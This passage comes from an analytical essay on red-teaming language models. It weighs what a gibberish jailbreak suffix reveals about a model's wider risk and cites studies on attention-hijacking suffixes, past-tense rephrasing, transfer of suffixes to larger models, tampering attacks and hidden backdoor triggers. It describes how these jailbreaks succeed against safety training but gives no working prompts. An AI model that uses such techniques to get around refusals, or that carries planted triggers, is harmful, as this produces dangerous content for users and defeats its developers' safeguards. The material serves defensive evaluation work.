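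The reply is also informative. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, so even a very low rate of them suggests that the model sometimes chooses them. When A works, the model writes the phishing email the user asked for, which shows only that the suffix overcame a refusal. If the same suffix made the model begin a harmful plan nobody had requested, the developer would have reason to suspect a hidden condition and search for other inputs that meet it.

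Hilton would prefer to look inside the model. Several internal signals might each respond to a different clue about what year it is, and the harmful behaviour might occur only when all of them were active. Someone who found that structure could remove the behaviour without writing an input that triggers it. However, the center's methods of this kind are still less accurate than importance sampling.

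Without such tools, a developer can still consider what would make an input common. A date will become common as time passes, and an unfamiliar name may become common after a product launch or an epidemic. For A, the only plausible cause is somebody publishing the suffix, which the estimate for attackers already includes.

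## Whether failure on gibberish predicts failure on ordinary text

A could affect the risk estimate even if nobody published the suffix. Premise 4 of the zero-weight argument is that the failure is not evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs. If that is wrong, a developer who learns about A should expect more failures on inputs that users actually send, including questions from people who know nothing about jailbreaks.

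When the suffix makes the model write a phishing email, the developer might draw any of three conclusions:

- The model can write phishing emails, so its refusals don't show that it lacks the ability.
- The model tends to write them, so some people who ask in ordinary words will get one.
- The model's safeguards are weak in general, so it will also fail on attacks and subjects that the red team hasn't tried.

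A model can have an ability and never do any harm with it. A tendency to comply or weak safeguards would matter more, because either would make the inputs people send more likely to elicit harmful outputs.

### How far a success should move the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about a model: that its risk is elevated ("unsafe") or acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure finds a failure in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. (Both describe the whole procedure, unlike the elicitation probability, which describes a single query.) By Bayes' rule, finding a failure multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by q₁/q₀, and finding none multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The further apart q₁ and q₀ are, the better the procedure distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable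 ones.

| Chance of success on an unsafe model | Chance of success on an acceptable model | Odds after a success | Odds after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | × 1.06 | × 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged | unchanged |

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. A success raises this to 69% if the search has the rates in the top row, but only to 21% if it has those in the middle row. The developer can't tell these cases apart from an attack success rate alone, because it doesn't include q₀.

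Kaur mostly discusses searches that find nothing, and measures the evidence they provide in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. One fruitless run of the 90%/10% search provides 3.17 bits. A fixed list would need about 4,400 test prompts to provide as much, if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000. Five fruitless runs of the 90%/85% search provide 2.92 bits, and if the two rates are equal, no number of runs provides any evidence. All these rates are illustrative, not measured. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a vendor that sells security testing, and the conclusion that one skilled campaign can replace thousands of prompts suits that business. But the arithmetic is simple, and it also shows that a campaign can provide no evidence at all.

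When a search nearly always succeeds, a success is weak evidence about whether a model is unsafe, and a failure is stronger evidence. This seems to be true of the strongest gibberish searches on small open models. In the perplexity tests described earlier, the unrestricted random search succeeded on 89% of requests, averaged over ten models. Nobody has sorted those models into unsafe and acceptable ones. If half were unsafe, the search must have succeeded at least 78% of the time on the acceptable ones, so a success would multiply the odds that a model is unsafe by at most 1.3. A success against a model that usually resists such searches would be more informative, provided that unsafe models resist them less.

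The developer can measure q₁ by running the same search on a model it knows is unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

A's 80% success rate is the share of harmful requests on which one finished suffix works, not q₁ or q₀. Kaur would count the whole search that produced the suffix as one trial, however many token swaps it involved, because each swap depended on the results of earlier ones. Testing A on another thousand requests would measure this rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show how often the same search succeeds against acceptable models.

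Kaur also measured how closely two standard lists of harmful test requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, both by word frequencies (0.18 against 0.057) and by a neural network's measure of meaning (0.19 against 0.055). So even readable test prompts are far from ordinary use, and results on them can't be used to predict failures on ordinary queries without some further reason to connect the two. The test prompts may be much closer to what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur could not check this because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists.

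### Whether the model has the ability

When a gibberish prompt succeeds in eliciting a harmful output, the success is strongest as evidence of what the model can do. If a procedure has a chance ε of reporting a harmful output that the model didn't produce, then by Kaur's reasoning a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce that output by 1/ε. With a 5% chance of a false report, the odds rise twentyfold. A long run of refusals hardly lowers the odds, because a model that complies once in a million tries would refuse almost as consistently as one that never complies.

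A success is less informative if the search supplied the harmful content. In 2024, Cherepanova and Zou searched for nonsense prompts that would make models produce 800 target sentences, like the one about the footballer. On LLaMA2-7B, they succeeded for 55% of toxic sentences, 40% of opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 29% of news headlines and 20% of sentences from corporate emails. These successes don't show that the model had memorized the sentences or would have written them unprompted, because the researchers specified every word in advance.

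The developer should therefore check how much of the harmful reply was already in the search's target. If the target was only "Sure, here is a phishing email" and the model went on to write a convincing one, the email came from the model. Long replies are also less likely to have come from the target, because the search succeeds less often with long targets. On LLaMA2-7B, its success rate was 71% for targets of up to ten tokens but below 10% for those longer than 22.

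Toxic sentences were easier to produce than Wikipedia sentences from a model with safety training. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the training had not reached gibberish inputs. Predictability may also explain part of the gap, since the toxic and Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable to the models. When the targets were random strings, success fell below 3%.

Another comparison supports the idea that safety training had not reached nonsense inputs. The researchers asked the models in plain English to repeat each sentence, and measured how likely the models then were to produce it. Of the four kinds of sentence, toxic ones were the least likely for LLaMA2-7B to produce after the plain request, as one would hope after safety training, but the most likely after the nonsense prompts. This favours premise 4, because the model's behaviour on nonsense was a poor guide to its behaviour on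 English.

The fragility of the prompts also counts against a general tendency. Changing a single token usually stops them from working, and Cherepanova and Zou found that removing the punctuation cut the success rate of working prompts to below 3%. If a model had a general tendency to write phishing emails, removing one bracket from the prompt should not prevent it from doing so this often.

But one of their results suggests that the success rate of nonsense prompts can reflect how a model was trained. They tested a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Nonsense prompts could make the original model produce 66% of a set of sentences about Harry Potter. They were still fairly successful on the version trained to forget, which produced 36%.

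### How a suffix overrides the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that different suffixes exploit some of the same weaknesses, so the developer can learn from A about more than A itself. They used the 2023 suffix search to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and tuned each one on a single harmful request. They then combined the suffixes with 741 requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

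To find out why, the researchers traced how the suffix affects the reply. A chatbot's software places a few formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply should begin. The model moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through a process called attention. When they blocked attention from the suffix to these formatting tokens, nearly all of 1,000 successful jailbreaks failed. When they copied the attention results at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded.

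They measured the suffix's influence with a "dominance score". If y is everything that attention adds at the last formatting token, and y_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix, the score is

D = (y_suffix · y) / |y|²

The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1. Suffixes from the search scored at least 1.5 times as high as other text in the same position, and the request's score fell almost to zero in some layers of the model. In effect, the model started its reply with little information about what the user had asked for. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layers.

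This is evidence that A exposes a weakness affecting many subjects. A developer who found the suffix using a request for phishing advice should expect it to work on some requests about weapons too. That is relevant to the risk from attackers, but it doesn't imply that the model fails on weapons questions without a suffix.

The mechanism was also much weaker in other kinds of prompt, including hand-written jailbreaks that order the model to begin by agreeing. The difference is one of degree, since starting the search from a hand-written jailbreak helped it find suffixes with more influence. Still, A and C probably succeed for largely different reasons. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the formatting tokens, the success rate of suffixes fell from 60% to between 9% and 24% on three small models, while scores on tests of usefulness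 fell by about two percentage points or less. They didn't try this against role-plays, and there is little reason to expect it would stop C.

### Comparing attacks across 65 models

If gibberish failures predict other failures, models that are weak against gibberish attacks should also be weak against readable ones. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that they are, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They tested 65 models, made up of copies saved at several stages of this training and one published model. They tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks and measured how much each attack raised a model's score on a multiple-choice test.

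Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two were searches that produce nonsense, and one of the readable attacks was a hand-written introduction that presented the test as an answer key checked by experts. Across the 65 models, the success rates of any two input attacks correlated at between 0.78 and 0.97. If nonsense drew more knowledge out of a model, readable text generally did too.

The other six attacks tampered with the model itself, by changing its internal activations or its weights. This is even less natural than gibberish, because no user of a commercial chatbot can do it. Yet several kinds of tampering also predicted which models were weak against text attacks, so a test can be informative even if its method could never occur in deployment. The researchers also used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from any input attack. Including tampering in the set raised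 the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further, also gave a good cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a secret attack as a further test, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. In one case, the input attacks badly underestimated how much knowledge the model still had. The model scored 26% on the biology test, close to guessing, and the best input attack raised this only to 28%, but fine-tuning raised it to 66%, not far from the original model's 70%.

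These correlations are much higher than expected if premise 4 were true, but they apply to a narrow case. All 65 models descend from one original, and many are copies of the same model saved a few training steps apart, so they are not 65 independent tests. The test measured whether the models could answer biology questions, which concerns their ability more than their tendency to misbehave. The readable inputs were attacks, not questions from ordinary users.

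The results were weaker outside this case. Success at recovering knowledge on one biology test did not strongly predict success on another test from the institute. In a second experiment, which is closer to finding A, the researchers tried to jailbreak nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They saw no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of input attacks, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

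### Artificial tests and natural failures

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same question some years earlier. They had learned to make classifiers resist artificial changes, such as added noise or tiny alterations calculated by an attacker, and hoped this would help with ordinary variation in photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 classifiers under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

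They first had to deal with the fact that better classifiers tend to do better on everything. For each classifier they calculated

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on changed images that one would expect from an ordinary classifier with that standard score. A positive ρ means that the classifier copes with the change better than its general quality would predict.

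Taori and colleagues compared this extra robustness to artificial changes with extra robustness on a new set of natural photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for calculated attacks. A classifier's resistance to attacks therefore did not help predict how it would handle new photographs. They also mention a language study that reached a similar conclusion about artificial and natural one-word substitutions.

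Classifiers trained against calculated attacks did, however, do better than expected on neighbouring frames of a video, by 6.7 percentage points on one set and 4.9 on another. They were so much less accurate overall that ordinary classifiers still beat them. Some also did better than expected on drawings and sculptures of familiar objects. The video result makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do an image and its attacked version. By analogy, a gibberish trigger might predict failures on badly garbled text better than on well-formed questions, but none of these studies tested that.

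The image study also suggests caution about the results from the 65 language models. Che and colleagues measured each model's improvement over its starting score, but they didn't separate its weakness to a particular attack from how thoroughly it had forgotten the biology. The success of two attacks could be correlated simply because both recover more knowledge from models that retain more.

Language models trained to resist gibberish provide a more direct test. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had another model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, such as "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?", and made 20 attempts at each request. One target was R2D2, which its developers had trained against the 2023 suffix search. By GPT-4's judgment, R2D2 gave a harmful answer to 98% of the requests, the highest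 rate of the eight models in the main comparison. By a second judge's, the figure was 56%. R2D2 was also the weakest against direct requests, so the training against suffixes may not have made it worse, but that training did not protect the model from a change of tense.

Gibberish also gave the wrong safety ranking for two OpenAI models. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried suffixes that other researchers had tuned on Vicuna. These worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o was far safer. With past-tense questions and the same judge, the figures were 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A person could ask a past-tense question out of ordinary curiosity, so a developer relying on the suffixes would have missed the failures that were more likely to occur.

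The 1% figure partly reflects the quality of the suffixes available at the time. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) report in *SALSA* that newer nonsense suffixes, learned from three small models, worked on 45% of requests to GPT-4o when they tried several suffixes per request. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that suffixes tuned on a very small model worked on a larger one, though the quality of the suffix and the robustness of the target limited their success. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was poor.

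Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained against attacks remain vulnerable to questions rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write, and propose generating more of the prompts people are likely to write.

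Tests on more recent models suggest the same, though none used optimised suffixes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models and counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. A family of attacks using fixed disguises, which included Base64, ciphers and some readable templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. A readable attack that kept rewriting its prompt in response to refusals succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. A red team that tried only the disguises would have ranked these two models correctly but greatly underestimated how often each could fail.

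Franco's results also show that readable attacks can differ in how well they separate models. Among requests that drew any reply, the rewriting attack succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Persuasion in a single message succeeded on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. The rewriting attack beat all three models more often than persuasion did, but barely distinguished between them, while persuasion revealed a difference of more than tenfold. (Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of this.)

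A readable test is therefore not necessarily predictive. OpenAI's challenging prompts came from real users, but they predicted the direction of changes in real traffic only 54% of the time. A gibberish suffix shares the problem that someone selected it for being hard, and it may also work through a mechanism that ordinary text rarely triggers.

### Putting the indirect evidence into the estimate

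The developer can still include A's indirect effect in the risk formula. Suppose that 500 of the 10 million ordinary queries a day are plain questions on dangerous subjects, like the one about Molotov cocktails. A model with weak safeguards would answer 10% of them harmfully, which is 50 failures a day, and a sound model would answer 1% harmfully, which is five. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the safeguards are weak, the expected number is 14 failures a day.

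How much finding A changes that number depends on how much more often the search succeeds against weak models than sound ones. If it succeeds against 90% of weak models and 85% of sound ones, the expected number rises to 14.4. If it succeeds against only 10% of sound ones, the number rises to 36. Those extra 22 failures a day would be more than B causes, even though nobody had sent the suffix. Premise 4 could therefore be badly wrong if the search succeeds mainly against weak models, but nearly right if it succeeds against every model.

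But when the developer can write the questions down, it can test the model on them directly instead of relying on this inference. It could send the model 300 plain questions on dangerous subjects. A weak model would answer about 30 harmfully and a sound one about three, so the result would show which kind it is, almost regardless of A. The developer could also send A's harmful requests without the suffix, in the past tense and in other languages. If the model refuses them all over many attempts, then A probably reflects a weakness to suffixes, unless somebody planted it.

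The remaining inputs are those the developer hasn't thought of. The developer can't test these directly, so indirect evidence would be most useful here. Che and colleagues' correlations are a reason to raise the estimate for these inputs slightly after finding A. The past-tense results are a reason not to lower it much after a suffix search finds nothing.
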